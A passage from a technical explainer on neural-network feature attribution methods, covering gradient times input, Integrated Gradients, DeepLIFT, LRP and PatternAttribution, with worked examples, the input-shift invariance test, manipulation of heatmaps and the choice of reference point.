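In the second row, the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 1)$ consists of the points $(3\alpha, \alpha)$. The first unit's input is $2\alpha - 1$, so it switches on halfway along the line and contributes its gradient of $(1, -1)$ only over the second half. The average gradient is then $(0.5, 0.5)$, which gives scores of $(1.5, 0.5)$ that sum to the output of 2. Gradient times input assigns 3 to the first feature, although setting both features to zero would lower the output by only 2.

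The third row is a useful check on the idea that biases cause the gap. The bias is just as large as in the second row, but Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agree, because the first unit is active along the whole line. With a zero reference point, the gap for feature $i$ is

$$x_i \times (\text{average gradient along the line} - \text{gradient at the input})$$

In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only where a unit switches on or off. The gap therefore measures how much this switching matters on the path from zero to the input. Biases make switching possible, but even a large bias creates no gap if it never causes a unit to switch.

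*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) rewrites fourteen attribution methods as Taylor expansions. Gradient times input corresponds to the first-order terms. The other methods add higher-order terms, including interactions that they have to divide between features. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, the expansion towards zero splits the output of 1 into $1 + 1 - 1$. The first two terms are the gradient-times-input scores, and the $-1$ is the interaction. Integrated Gradients divides the interaction equally, so each feature gets $\tfrac12$.

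### Transformers

Removing biases isn't enough to make the methods agree in a transformer. Many open transformer language models have no biases in their linear layers. Yet Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found that the gradients multiplied by the input embeddings did not add up to the output of Llama 3, Gemma 3 or Qwen 3 models.

One reason is normalisation, which divides a vector by a measure of its own size. Doubling the vector then leaves the result unchanged, so $F(\alpha x) = F(x)$, and the gradient-times-input scores sum to zero whatever the output is. Take a simplified version that divides the first feature by the length of the vector:

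$$F(x_1, x_2) = \frac{x_1}{\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}}$$

At $(3, 4)$ the output is 0.6 and the gradient is $(0.128, -0.096)$. Gradient times input gives $(0.384, -0.384)$. If we treat the length as a constant 5, the gradient becomes $(0.2, 0)$ and the scores become $(0.6, 0)$, which sum to the output.

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found this collapse in LayerNorm, a common normalisation layer, and a less severe loss in attention heads. An attention head outputs a weighted average of its inputs, with weights that also depend on the inputs. To fix both problems, they treat the attention weights and the divisor in LayerNorm as constants during the backward pass, then run ordinary gradient times input. They proved that this is equivalent to applying LRP's rule for linear layers to both components. The modified method takes no longer than the original and is usually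 faster, because there is less to differentiate.

Golden did the same and also froze the nonlinear part of the activation functions. The scores then reproduced the model's output to about one part in a million. This accuracy is less informative than it sounds, because freezing turns every layer into a fixed matrix multiplying its input, so the scores have to add up to the output. A word can also affect the output by changing an attention head's weights, but the scores omit this effect because those weights are held constant.

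AttnLRP, a later variant, keeps this influence by dividing relevance equally between the two factors of every product. Arras and colleagues showed that it, too, is gradient times input with a modified gradient. For a product $ab$, they replace the expression with

$$\tfrac12\, ab + \big[\tfrac12\, ab\big]_{\text{constant}}$$

The value is still $ab$, but the derivative with respect to $a$ is now $\tfrac12 b$, so multiplying by $a$ gives $\tfrac12 ab$, half the relevance. Their version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as an existing toolbox that calculates the relevance explicitly in each layer.

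Recent work has made this the standard way to write such methods. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) combines the halving rule and the constant divisor with a rule for activation functions that uses $f(z)/z$, the ratio in Ancona and colleagues' table. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a similar recipe to forecasting models. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes AttnLRP and two newer methods, GIM and RelP, as gradient times input with manual changes to backpropagation.

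Unlike gradient times input, Arora and colleagues' own method learns through training which internal components of a language model matter, but they prove that its first training gradient equals gradient times input with the average subtracted, calculated at a point between two inputs. After one training step, its expected scores match a weighted form of Integrated Gradients, again with the average subtracted, and it goes beyond these methods only with further training.

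### When beating gradient times input means little

These equivalences limit what outperforming gradient times input can show. If DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients does better on an ordinary ReLU network with a zero reference point, the advantage must come from units that switch between the reference point and the input, since the methods are otherwise identical. That may be a real improvement, as in the second row of the worked example, but only in how the method handles those units. On a bias-free version of the same network the methods would tie, which would not be evidence against the more elaborate one. PatternAttribution could still differ there, because it changes the weights in the backward pass as well as the treatment of nonlinearities.

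A difference in reference point alone can also make one method outperform another. For the linear function $F(x) = 2x$ at $x = 3$, Integrated Gradients with a reference point of 1 gives 4, and gradient times input gives 6. The results differ because Integrated Gradients measures the change from 1, while gradient times input measures it from 0. A fairer comparison multiplies the gradient by $x - x'$, where $x'$ is the reference point, and this also gives 4. Arora and colleagues use this form, with a second prompt as the reference point.

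Which method performs best can also depend on whether the test removes features one at a time or many together. Ancona and colleagues define a strict requirement that the scores of any group of features should sum to the change in output when all of them are set to zero. They prove that the methods in their table meet it for groups of every size only if the model is linear, in which case the methods are identical. For any other model, one method may be more accurate for single features and another for large groups.

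In transformers, unmodified gradient times input is a weak baseline. In Arras and colleagues' test on GPT-2 small, it identified the subject of a sentence no more often than random scores did. A new method for language models that beats only this version may only correct for normalisation, which takes a one-line code change. The version that treats attention weights and divisors as constants is a more demanding comparison and takes the same compute to run.

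## Shifting every input by a constant

Gradient times input measures every feature from zero, so its scores change when the data's zero point moves. For example, suppose a linear model predicts a shop's ice-cream sales as $10\,T + 50$, where $T$ is the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 20 °C it predicts 250 sales, and gradient times input gives the temperature a score of 200. With $T$ in kelvins, the same model is $10\,T - 2681.5$. It still predicts 250 sales, but the temperature's score is now 2,931.5.

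In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans and colleagues turned this kind of change into a test for attribution methods on neural networks.

### Building the second network

The test starts with a trained network $f_1$ and a vector $m$ with one entry per feature. The experimenter adds $m$ to every input and subtracts $w \cdot m$ from the bias of each first-layer unit, where $w$ contains that unit's weights. The two changes cancel:

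$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

Every first-layer unit therefore receives the same value as before, and so does every unit above it. This gives a second network, $f_2$, which needs no training. It has the same weights as the first, and $f_2(x + m) = f_1(x)$ for every $x$. The gradient of $f_2$ at $x + m$ also equals the gradient of $f_1$ at $x$.

An attribution method $A$ has input invariance under this shift if

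$$A(f_2,\ x + m) = A(f_1,\ x)$$

More broadly, Kindermans and colleagues require a method to mirror the model's sensitivity to transformations of the input. A transformation that doesn't affect the model should therefore not affect the attribution.

Input invariance compares two networks that generally give different outputs for the same input and match only when the second one gets the shifted version. Implementation invariance instead compares networks that give the same output for the same input. A method can have either property without the other.

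For the experiment, they trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The shift subtracted 1 from every pixel, which gave values from −1 to 0. They ran each method on both networks, which each had an accuracy of 98.3%, and compared the heatmaps by eye. The lack of a numerical measure of similarity matters little for most methods, because the outcome follows from the formula.

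The cancellation is exact for a fully connected first layer like this one. A convolutional layer uses one bias per filter at every position, so it can cancel a uniform shift but generally not one that varies across the image. Even a uniform shift leaves errors at the edges if the layer pads the image with zeros and the padding isn't shifted too. Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes the test as a metric. The metric uses a shift of −1 by default and supports only constant shifts.

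### One neuron, two sets of scores

A single unit, $F = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5)$ at the input $(1, 0.5)$, illustrates the effect on gradient times input. Shifting both features by −1 gives $w \cdot m = -2 + 1 = -1$, so the bias rises by 1.

| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $(1, 0.5)$ | $(0, -0.5)$ |
| Bias | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | $(2, -1)$ | $(2, -1)$ |
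| Gradient times input | $(2, -0.5)$ | $(0, 0.5)$ |
| Sum of the scores | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The first feature had all the positive credit and now has none, and the second feature's score has changed sign. The scores and the bias add up to 2 in both columns, so the shift has moved one unit of credit from the inputs to the bias.

The same thing happens in any ReLU network, whose output Srinivas and Fleuret decompose into input terms and bias terms. The score of feature $i$ changes by $m_i\, \partial F / \partial x_i$. The output and the deeper bias terms don't change, so the first-layer bias terms change by a total of $-\sum_i m_i\, \partial F / \partial x_i$. Since the experimenter can choose any $m$, how credit is divided between inputs and biases depends on the encoding as well as on what the network learned.

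Completeness doesn't determine which encoding is right. Shifting the example by $(0.25, 0)$ or by $(0, -0.5)$ reduces the bias to zero, so in both cases the scores sum to the full output of 2. But the scores are $(2.5, -0.5)$ after the first shift and $(2, 0)$ after the second.

On MNIST, changing the encoding changes which pixels can have a nonzero score. With values from 0 to 1, the black background is zero and always scores zero. With values from −1 to 0, fully white strokes score zero, and each background pixel scores the negative of its gradient. Kindermans and colleagues found that the two heatmaps differed, as they must under this arithmetic.

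It's debatable whether this makes the method unreliable. Setting a feature to zero turns a pixel black in the first encoding and white in the second, so different scores are reasonable. This defence works for a user who chose zero deliberately, but many users take the encoding from a data-loading script and may never ask what zero stands for.

Such shifts are routine, because standardising data includes subtracting the mean. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos in weather research. They first standardised the three variables, so zero represented each variable's average. A variable close to its average therefore gets a gradient-times-input score close to zero, however sensitive the forecast is to it. In the original units, the same variable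 could get a large score.

Subtracting the dataset mean from each input can also remedy the problem. Shifting every input by $m$ shifts the mean by $m$ too, so the centred inputs stay the same, and gradient times input on them passes the test for any $m$. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that normalising the data to counter the shift would make many of the methods invariant to it, but warn that this wouldn't work for every other transformation. Centring also makes the average input the reference point, which may not suit the question.

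Srinivas and Fleuret see the test as part of the conflict between local and global attribution. They say it is used to criticise global methods for lacking a local property, much as the DeepLIFT paper uses saturation examples to criticise local methods for lacking a global one. They call input invariance a stronger form of their local requirement, which is incompatible with completeness. That may be true of the broad definition of input invariance, which requires a map to mirror the model's sensitivity, but it isn't true of the shift test, because Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness and also passes the test if its reference point moves with the data.

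### Why the gradient and Guided Backpropagation pass

The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation don't multiply by the input. Their backward passes depend only on the weights, the positions of the maxima in any pooling layers, and which ReLUs were active, and the shift changes none of these. In the experiment, both methods produced identical heatmaps for the two networks. DeConvNet wasn't among the methods compared, but the same reasoning applies to it.

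SmoothGrad behaves like whichever method it averages. Adding noise $\eta$ to the two inputs gives $x + \eta$ and $x + m + \eta$, which again differ by exactly $m$. If the underlying method is the gradient, each noisy copy gives the same result in both networks, and so does the average. If it is gradient times input, the average changes by

$$m_i \times \big(\text{average of } \partial F/\partial x_i \text{ over the noisy copies}\big)$$

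As expected, SmoothGrad passed the experiment when applied to the gradient and to the signal methods, and failed when applied to gradient times input. An exact match requires the same noise in both runs. A user who sets the noise level from the range of pixel values also has to keep that level the same in both runs, because a patterned shift can change the range.

The gradient and signal methods pass partly because the two networks have identical weights. Kindermans and colleagues add that these methods would fail if the weights differed, even if the networks made identical predictions for every input. This is true of Guided Backpropagation. The functions $x$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ are equal everywhere, but at $x = -1$ Guided Backpropagation gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second, because it blocks the negative value that arrives at the second ReLU. The gradient is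 1 for both because it is implementation invariant.

The gradient can differ if the networks agree only on realistic inputs. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It then adds

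$$1000 \times (0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes})$$

to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient goes from $(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0)$ to $(0.9,\ 400.1,\ -1000)$, and gender now looks negligible.

Anders and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the gradient, gradient times input and one form of LRP. Suppose the data lie on a $d$-dimensional surface in a space of $D$ features. Then for any suitably rescaled target heatmap, some classifier agrees with the original on all the data and has a heatmap within a mean squared error of $d/D$ of the target. For images, $d$ is probably far smaller than $D$, so the heatmap can be changed almost arbitrarily without changing the classifier's output on the data.

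They fix this by keeping only the part of the attribution that points along the data. In the bank example, removing the direction in which applicants never vary gives both classifiers an attribution of about $(0.90,\ 0.09,\ 0.03)$, which makes the weight on gender visible again.

The gradient's invariance also applies only to derivatives with respect to the *input*. For the single neuron above, the derivative with respect to the weights is the input, so it changes from $(1, 0.5)$ to $(0, -0.5)$ under the shift. Engineers often use weight gradients to decide which parts of a network to remove. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested this practice on transformers by multiplying an attention head's query weights by a constant and dividing its key weights by the same constant, which leaves every output unchanged. In the most extreme case, four of the 22 heads chosen for removal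 differed between two versions of one sentiment classifier. After pruning, one version had an accuracy of 50.92% and the other 94.84%.

### The pattern methods

Kindermans and colleagues report identical heatmaps for PatternNet and PatternAttribution too. They describe PatternAttribution as invariant by construction because its patterns depend on the covariance of the data, and adding a constant to a variable doesn't change its covariances.

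This argument is correct for the linear pattern, $\mathrm{cov}[x, y] / \mathrm{var}(y)$. However, the formula that Kindermans and colleagues published for ReLU units mixes averages over active inputs with an average over all inputs. Substituting $x + m$ for $x$ in the numerator gives

$$\mathbb{E}_+[(x+m)\,y] - \mathbb{E}_+[x+m]\,\mathbb{E}[y] = \mathbb{E}_+[xy] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y] + m\,\big(\mathbb{E}_+[y] - \mathbb{E}[y]\big)$$

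The shift introduces the last term. When the unit is sometimes inactive, the average of $y$ over active inputs is higher than its average over all inputs, so this term adds a multiple of the shift to the pattern. The result is the same whether or not $y$ includes the bias.

The effect can be large. Take the signal-and-distractor example again, with weights $(1, -1)$ and $y$ spread evenly between −1 and 1. The formula gives the correct pattern, $(1, 0)$, when the distractor averages zero, but subtracting 1 from both features lowers that average to −1. The bias doesn't even need adjusting, because $w \cdot m = 0$. Since $\mathbb{E}_+[y] = 0.5$ and $\mathbb{E}[y] = 0$, the numerator changes from $(\tfrac13, 0)$ to

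$$\big(\tfrac13,\ 0\big) + 0.5 \times (-1,\ -1) = \big(-\tfrac16,\ -\tfrac12\big)$$

The denominator, the weights times the numerator, is still $\tfrac13$, so the pattern becomes $(-0.5, -1.5)$. For an output of 1, PatternAttribution's scores change from $(1, 0)$ to $(-0.5, 1.5)$, which gives all the positive credit to the feature that contains only the distractor.

The claim of invariance does hold in several cases:

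- The method uses the linear pattern.
- Every first-layer unit is active for every input, so the two averages of $y$ are equal. (Later layers don't matter here, because their inputs never change.)
- The method uses the version of the formula from Sixt and colleagues, which averages only over active inputs and so has no extra term.
- The experimenter estimates the patterns once, on the original data, and reuses them for the second network.

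The last case might explain the identical heatmaps in the experiment. Kindermans and colleagues argue that PatternNet's result depends only on the weights and patterns, which is a sufficient argument if both networks share the same patterns. The extra term could also have been too small to see. The pattern code in SignXAI, a software package for explanations, mixes the averages in the same way as the published formula, so it produces the extra term too. If ReLU patterns are re-estimated with this code after the encoding changes, they can be expected to change.

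### Making a digit's heatmap show a cat

The shift doesn't have to be uniform. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat to show that someone can choose the heatmap first and work out the shift from it. Let $\hat x$ be one particular digit and $\hat s$ the desired heatmap. Dividing and subtracting pixel by pixel, the required shift is

$$m = \frac{\hat s}{\partial f_1(\hat x)/\partial x} - \hat x$$

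The shifted digit is then $\hat s$ divided by the gradient, and multiplying it by the gradient gives exactly $\hat s$.

A suitable shift can give a feature any score, unless its gradient is zero, in which case its score is always zero. For example, the single neuron has gradient $(2, -1)$ at $(1, 0.5)$, so the original scores are $(2, -0.5)$. To get scores of $(0, 3)$ instead, the shift must be $(-1, -3.5)$. The input becomes $(0, -3)$ and the bias becomes $-1$, so the output is still $3 - 1 = 2$.

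An unrestricted shift would have left only the cat in the digit's heatmap. Kindermans and colleagues therefore clipped every entry of $m$ to between −0.3 and 0.3, which kept the digit visible. Clipping the neuron's shift in the same way gives $(-0.3, -0.3)$ and scores of $(1.4, -0.2)$, only part of the way to the target.

Even with clipping, the cat was visible in the heatmaps from gradient times input, LRP, and Integrated Gradients with either a black or a zero reference point, but not in those from PatternAttribution. According to the calculation above, re-estimating the patterns with the published ReLU formula should have added some of the cat to the first-layer patterns. Its absence from the PatternAttribution heatmaps is another hint that the patterns were shared, although a shift of at most 0.3 might also leave only a faint trace.

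The attack is a fairly limited security threat. The attacker has to control both the preprocessing and the biases, and an inspector could notice the cat-shaped pattern, since the same one is added to every image. Subtracting the dataset's mean before attribution would remove the pattern. Kindermans and colleagues worry more about audio and language models, where people can't easily check the input or the attribution by eye. The uniform shift is probably the bigger practical problem, because a developer can introduce it by accident.

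### Small changes to the input

Methods that pass the shift test can still be easy to manipulate. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) left the network unchanged and searched for a barely visible change to the image that would make the heatmap match a target while keeping the network's output nearly constant. In one example, they gave a photograph of a dog the heatmap of a cat.

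The search used gradient descent to minimize the sum of two errors, one for the distance between the heatmap and its target and the other for the change in the network's output. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region, so the search has no direction to follow. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search and then tested the altered image on the original network.

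They did this for 100 images per method on VGG-16. The targets included heatmaps from the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and PatternAttribution, which had all passed the shift test, and from gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LRP. All six methods produced heatmaps close to their targets. No image changed class, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. The attack also worked on three other image classifiers and on a second dataset.

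A function of two features shows how the gradient can change so much while the output doesn't:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

The output is 0.001 at both $(0.501, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 0.501)$, but the gradient is $(1, -1)$ at the first point and $(-1, 1)$ at the second. The small change in input crosses the boundary where one ReLU switches off and the other switches on. A large network has many such boundaries, and an attacker can look for a combination of crossings that gives the desired heatmap. The constant shift never crosses a boundary, because it keeps every unit's activation the same.

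Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the gradient's direction changes more slowly when the network is smoother. They suggest replacing every ReLU with a softplus that rounds off the corners when computing the heatmap, but not when computing the prediction. For all six methods, this largely restored the heatmaps that the images had before they were altered, and it takes only one forward and one backward pass. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but typically takes 10 to 50 passes. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed heatmap directly, but Dombrowski and colleagues found it substantially harder to manipulate.

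## Reference-point methods under the same shift

Gradient times input always uses zero as its reference point, so the user cannot adjust it when the encoding of the data changes. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Deep Taylor Decomposition let the user choose the reference point, so whether they pass the shift test depends on how the user sets it after the shift.

### Results on the shifted digits

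Kindermans and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients with two reference points, a vector of zeros and a black image. Every pixel in the black image had the smallest value in the dataset, which was 0 for the original network and −1 for the shifted one. They ran Deep Taylor Decomposition with a zero root point, which gives an LRP rule, and with the root point that PatternAttribution learns. They then repeated the test with a patterned shift, adding a checkerboard to every digit instead of subtracting 1 from every pixel.

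| Method and reference point | Uniform shift | Checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, zeros | heatmap changes | heatmap changes |
| Integrated Gradients, black image | same heatmap | heatmap changes |
| LRP (zero root point) | heatmap changes | heatmap changes |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution root point | same heatmap | same heatmap |

The zero vector fails because the data move and it stays put. The black image follows a uniform shift, but a single pixel value can't follow a checkerboard. Taking the minimum separately at each pixel position would have fixed this, because the smallest value of $x_i + m_i$ over the dataset is the old minimum plus $m_i$, whatever the pattern. (PatternAttribution's result comes with the earlier caveat about re-estimating its patterns for ReLU units.)

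### The example neuron

The neuron from the previous section, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5)$, with input $(1, 0.5)$, gives a numerical example of this. Shifting both features by −1 raises the bias to 1.5. The neuron is active along the straight line from each reference point in the table to the input, so Integrated Gradients is the gradient $(2, -1)$ multiplied elementwise by the input minus the reference point.

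| Network | Reference point | Output there | Input minus reference point | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $(0, 0)$ | 0.5 | $(1, 0.5)$ | $(2, -0.5)$ |
| Shifted | $(0, 0)$ | 1.5 | $(0, -0.5)$ | $(0, 0.5)$ |
| Shifted | $(-1, -1)$ | 0.5 | $(1, 0.5)$ | $(2, -0.5)$ |

When the reference point is $(0, 0)$ in both networks, the scores change just as they did for gradient times input. Moving the reference point to $(-1, -1)$ restores the original scores.

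In a small version of the checkerboard, only the first feature shifts, by −1. The bias becomes 2.5 and the input becomes $(0, 0.5)$. If both features originally ran from 0 to 1, the smallest value in the data is now −1, so the black image is $(-1, -1)$ and the scores are $(2, -1.5)$. The old black image has moved to $(-1, 0)$, and using it as the reference point gives $(2, -0.5)$, the same scores as before the shift.

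### DeepLIFT and LRP

Kindermans and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, but its rules imply that its attributions stay the same if the input and the reference point both move by $m$ and the first-layer biases cancel the move. Every unit then has the same activation as before in the forward passes on both. Shrikumar and colleagues define every quantity in the method as a difference between these two passes, so the differences do not change, and neither do the ratios $\Delta y / \Delta x$ that the Rescale rule propagates backward. The same is true of RevealCancel, which also uses only the differences and the activations at the reference point.

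If the reference point stays at zero, the differences between the input and the reference change. For the neuron, DeepLIFT gives exactly the scores in the table, because a ReLU that is active at both the input and the reference has a ratio of 1.

LRP has no reference point that a user could move. For the neuron, the variant that includes the bias in its denominator gives the gradient-times-input scores, $(2, -0.5)$ before the shift and $(0, 0.5)$ after it. The basic rule, which omits the bias, gives $(2.67, -0.67)$ and $(0, 2)$. Both of these pairs sum to the full output of 2, so a rule can satisfy completeness and still give different scores after the shift. In a deep network, the relevance that reaches the first hidden layer doesn't change, because no activation above the input has changed. The scores change in the last step, which multiplies by the pixel values.

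A user of LRP can still choose a reference point indirectly, by encoding the data so that zero stands for the desired image and adjusting the biases to match. This also works for gradient times input.

### A fixed number and a fixed image

The case for the defence starts from a short calculation. Let $f_2$ be the shifted network, whose gradient at $x + m$ equals that of $f_1$ at $x$. If the input and the reference point both move by $m$, their difference stays the same, and each point on the new line is a point on the old line plus $m$. Therefore

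$$\mathrm{IG}(f_2,\ x + m,\ x' + m) = \mathrm{IG}(f_1,\ x,\ x')$$

for every constant vector $m$, patterned or not. Setting $x' = -m$ gives

$$\mathrm{IG}(f_2,\ x + m,\ 0) = \mathrm{IG}(f_1,\ x,\ -m)$$

The left side is the result that failed the test, and the right side is an ordinary explanation of the *original* network with a different reference image. In the digit experiment $m$ was −1 at every pixel, so $-m$ is an image of ones, which is white. Kindermans and colleagues had in effect compared a heatmap measured from black with one measured from white. The neuron example is consistent with this, since a reference point of $(1, 1)$ in the original network gives $(0, 0.5)$.

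On this view, the method was not at fault, and the mistake was to keep zero as the reference point after its meaning had changed. Before the dispute, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) had proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that a family of methods from economics gives the same attributions when a feature's zero point or units change, provided the function and reference point are adjusted to match. The family includes the Aumann–Shapley method for dividing costs, on which Integrated Gradients is modelled. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, later listed this property, affine scale invariance, among the axioms that single out Integrated Gradients. In their example, a model's temperature input should get the same attribution in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

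In the ice-cream model from the previous section, the score stays the same when the reference point is converted along with the temperature. With a reference point of 0 °C, a temperature of 20 °C scores 200. In kelvins, the same reference point is 273.15, and the score is still 200.

Sundararajan and Najmi also use the axiom in a proof, shifting each problem so that its reference point is zero. The shift doesn't change the scores, so a reference point of zero is only a choice of coordinates. Later theoretical papers, including *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), repeat the temperature example.

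Tan (2022) replies most directly to the shift test in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, rerunning the experiment with a uniform shift of 0.5. Tan argues that the original comparison was unfair because the black image moved with the shift while the zero vector stayed fixed. When Tan shifted the zero vector by 0.5 as well, the original heatmap returned.

Tan also reports that a cross-shaped shift changed the heatmap even when the reference point moved by the same cross, and concludes that a non-uniform shift creates an entirely new model. The calculation above rules this out, provided the biases cancel the cross. Tan's argument relies on a plot of the network's uncertainty about uniform images, which have the same value at every pixel. After a cross-shaped shift, the counterparts of those images are no longer uniform, so the plot omits them, but the Integrated Gradients path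 still passes through them. The mismatch Tan saw must come from the implementation, for instance from biases that did not cancel the shift exactly.

### The criticism that survives

The reply shows that the shift test is not evidence against Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, but it doesn't help someone who has hard-coded zero as the reference point. If a colleague edits the preprocessing script, that zero will then represent a different image, and the change can't be seen in the output. In the second row of the neuron's table, the scores sum to 0.5, which is exactly how much the neuron's output differs between the input and the reference point, so the usual check on the integral would pass.

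Kindermans and colleagues also object that, even without a shift, every score depends on a reference point that the user must pick because the method doesn't determine it. On ImageNet photographs, Integrated Gradients and Deep Taylor Decomposition each produced visibly different heatmaps for the same VGG-16 network when run with two different reference points. They want reference points that guarantee reliable results without case-by-case solutions.

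The advice that came with Integrated Gradients, to pick a reference input with a near-zero score and no signal, allows more than one choice. Sundararajan and colleagues added the second requirement because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and the attributions might then reflect the alteration. They say an image of random noise meets this requirement as well as a black one does, and they prefer black partly because edges look cleaner.

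Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* that black images and uniform noise are both statistical outliers for most trained classifiers. They suspect that no single reference point can suit all inputs and also stay close to the data, and that needing one may be a fundamental flaw in these methods.

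Defenders can answer that the reference point is part of the question, so changing it should change the answer. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. Sundararajan and Najmi's example of a rejected loan applicant shows a case where being able to choose is useful. If the reference point has the same age as the applicant, age gets no score, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change, such as getting a high-school diploma.

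This answer works well for loans but less well for photographs. Few people who ask why a network classified an image as a gazelle want a comparison with a black rectangle. When the user has no comparison in mind, the reference point is a technical default that still affects the explanation, and the critics are right to worry about it. The choice can also mislead researchers who are evaluating the method. A different study had found that networks with random weights produce explanations similar to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed this finding to the study's analysis, which ignored the signs of the scores and, for Integrated Gradients, counted pixels that score zero only because they match the reference point.

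### Completeness and the local linear piece

Some demands on attribution methods can't be met by any choice of reference point. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that when scores stay the same throughout a linear region, no fixed formula can, in general, recover the output from them.

Their proof turns the earlier count, of $D + 1$ numbers against $D$ scores, into a contradiction. Two different linear functions must share the same scores, so the formula would have to return identical outputs for both at every point of the region. For one feature, take $2x$ and $2x + 1$ with the gradient as the score. The score is 2 for both, and no formula can tell from it whether the output at $x = 3$ is 6 or 7. (Strictly, the proof also needs the scores to vary continuously with the weights and the intercept, since a sufficiently erratic code could pack $D + 1$ numbers into $D$.)

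With a reference point, the formula only has to recover the *difference* between two outputs, which is easier. Srinivas and Fleuret note two exceptions in which both requirements can hold. Either the network has no biases, or the input and reference point lie on the same linear piece, so the intercepts cancel.

In their example, Integrated Gradients from $(0, 0)$ ranks the second feature higher at $(1.5, 1.5)$ and the first feature higher at $(4, 4)$, although the gradient is $(3, 1)$ at both points. The reason is the path. On the way to $(1.5, 1.5)$, two thirds of the line lies in the region where the gradient is $(1, 3)$:

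$$1.5 \times \big[\tfrac23\,(1, 3) + \tfrac13\,(3, 1)\big] = (2.5,\ 3.5)$$

That region takes up only a quarter of the line to $(4, 4)$, which gives scores of $(10, 6)$. Srinivas and Fleuret call the flip counter-intuitive, but $(2.5, 3.5)$ accurately describes how the output rose from 0 to 6. The flip disappears when the reference point is in the same region as the two inputs. From $(1.1, 1.1)$, the scores are $(1.2, 0.4)$ and $(8.7, 2.9)$, so the first feature gets three times as much credit as the second in both cases.

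Integrated Gradients therefore cannot both keep its scores constant within a region and be complete across regions. A user has to decide which of these properties matters.

A method can satisfy both of Srinivas and Fleuret's requirements and still fail the shift test. Their own proposal reports the gradient together with every bias term, and it satisfies both requirements because it uses more than $D$ numbers. But it fails the shift test because the constant shift changes the example neuron's bias term from 0.5 to 1.5.

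### Choosing a reference point

Researchers have tried many reference points, but none has proved best. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, compared zeros, noise, blurred copies of the input and a "maximum distance" image, which gives each pixel the colour furthest from its own. The maximum distance image is meant to address a problem with Integrated Gradients, which assigns little importance to pixels close to the reference colour, even when they belong to the object. According to Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Sturmfels and colleagues found none of these options optimal.

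Tan argues that most proposed reference points are neutral for people or for the dataset, when they should be neutral for the model. A black image isn't neutral for a classifier that separates black images from white ones. Tan instead proposes the input that makes the network's class probabilities as even as possible, which a gradient search can find. This helps under the shift test because the most uncertain input of the shifted network is the old one plus $m$. The search will find it for any pattern of shift if it starts from the corresponding point. But the search resembles the procedure for making adversarial examples, so the warning about the microscope applies.

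Tan compared reference points for Integrated Gradients by replacing the pixels that had positive scores and measuring how much the network's uncertainty increased. Larger increases are better, and the table gives averages.

| Reference point | Fully connected network, handwritten digits | ResNet-18, small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.272 | 0.383 |
| Black | 0.250 | 0.381 |
| White | 0.188 | 0.396 |
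| Maximum distance | 0.131 | 0.379 |
| Uniform noise | 0.210 | 0.447 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.451 |
| Maximum uncertainty | 0.321 | 0.445 |
| *Random heatmap, for comparison* | 0.010 | 0.322 |

Uniform noise did worse than zeros on the digits and better on the photographs, so a ranking of reference points from one model doesn't carry over to another. The good results for maximum uncertainty deserve less weight, because the test replaces pixels with those of the maximum-uncertainty input, which is also Tan's reference point. Zeros and black also differ on the digits, because Tan had scaled the pixels to run from −0.42 to 2.82, which makes zero a dark grey at about 13% of full brightness.

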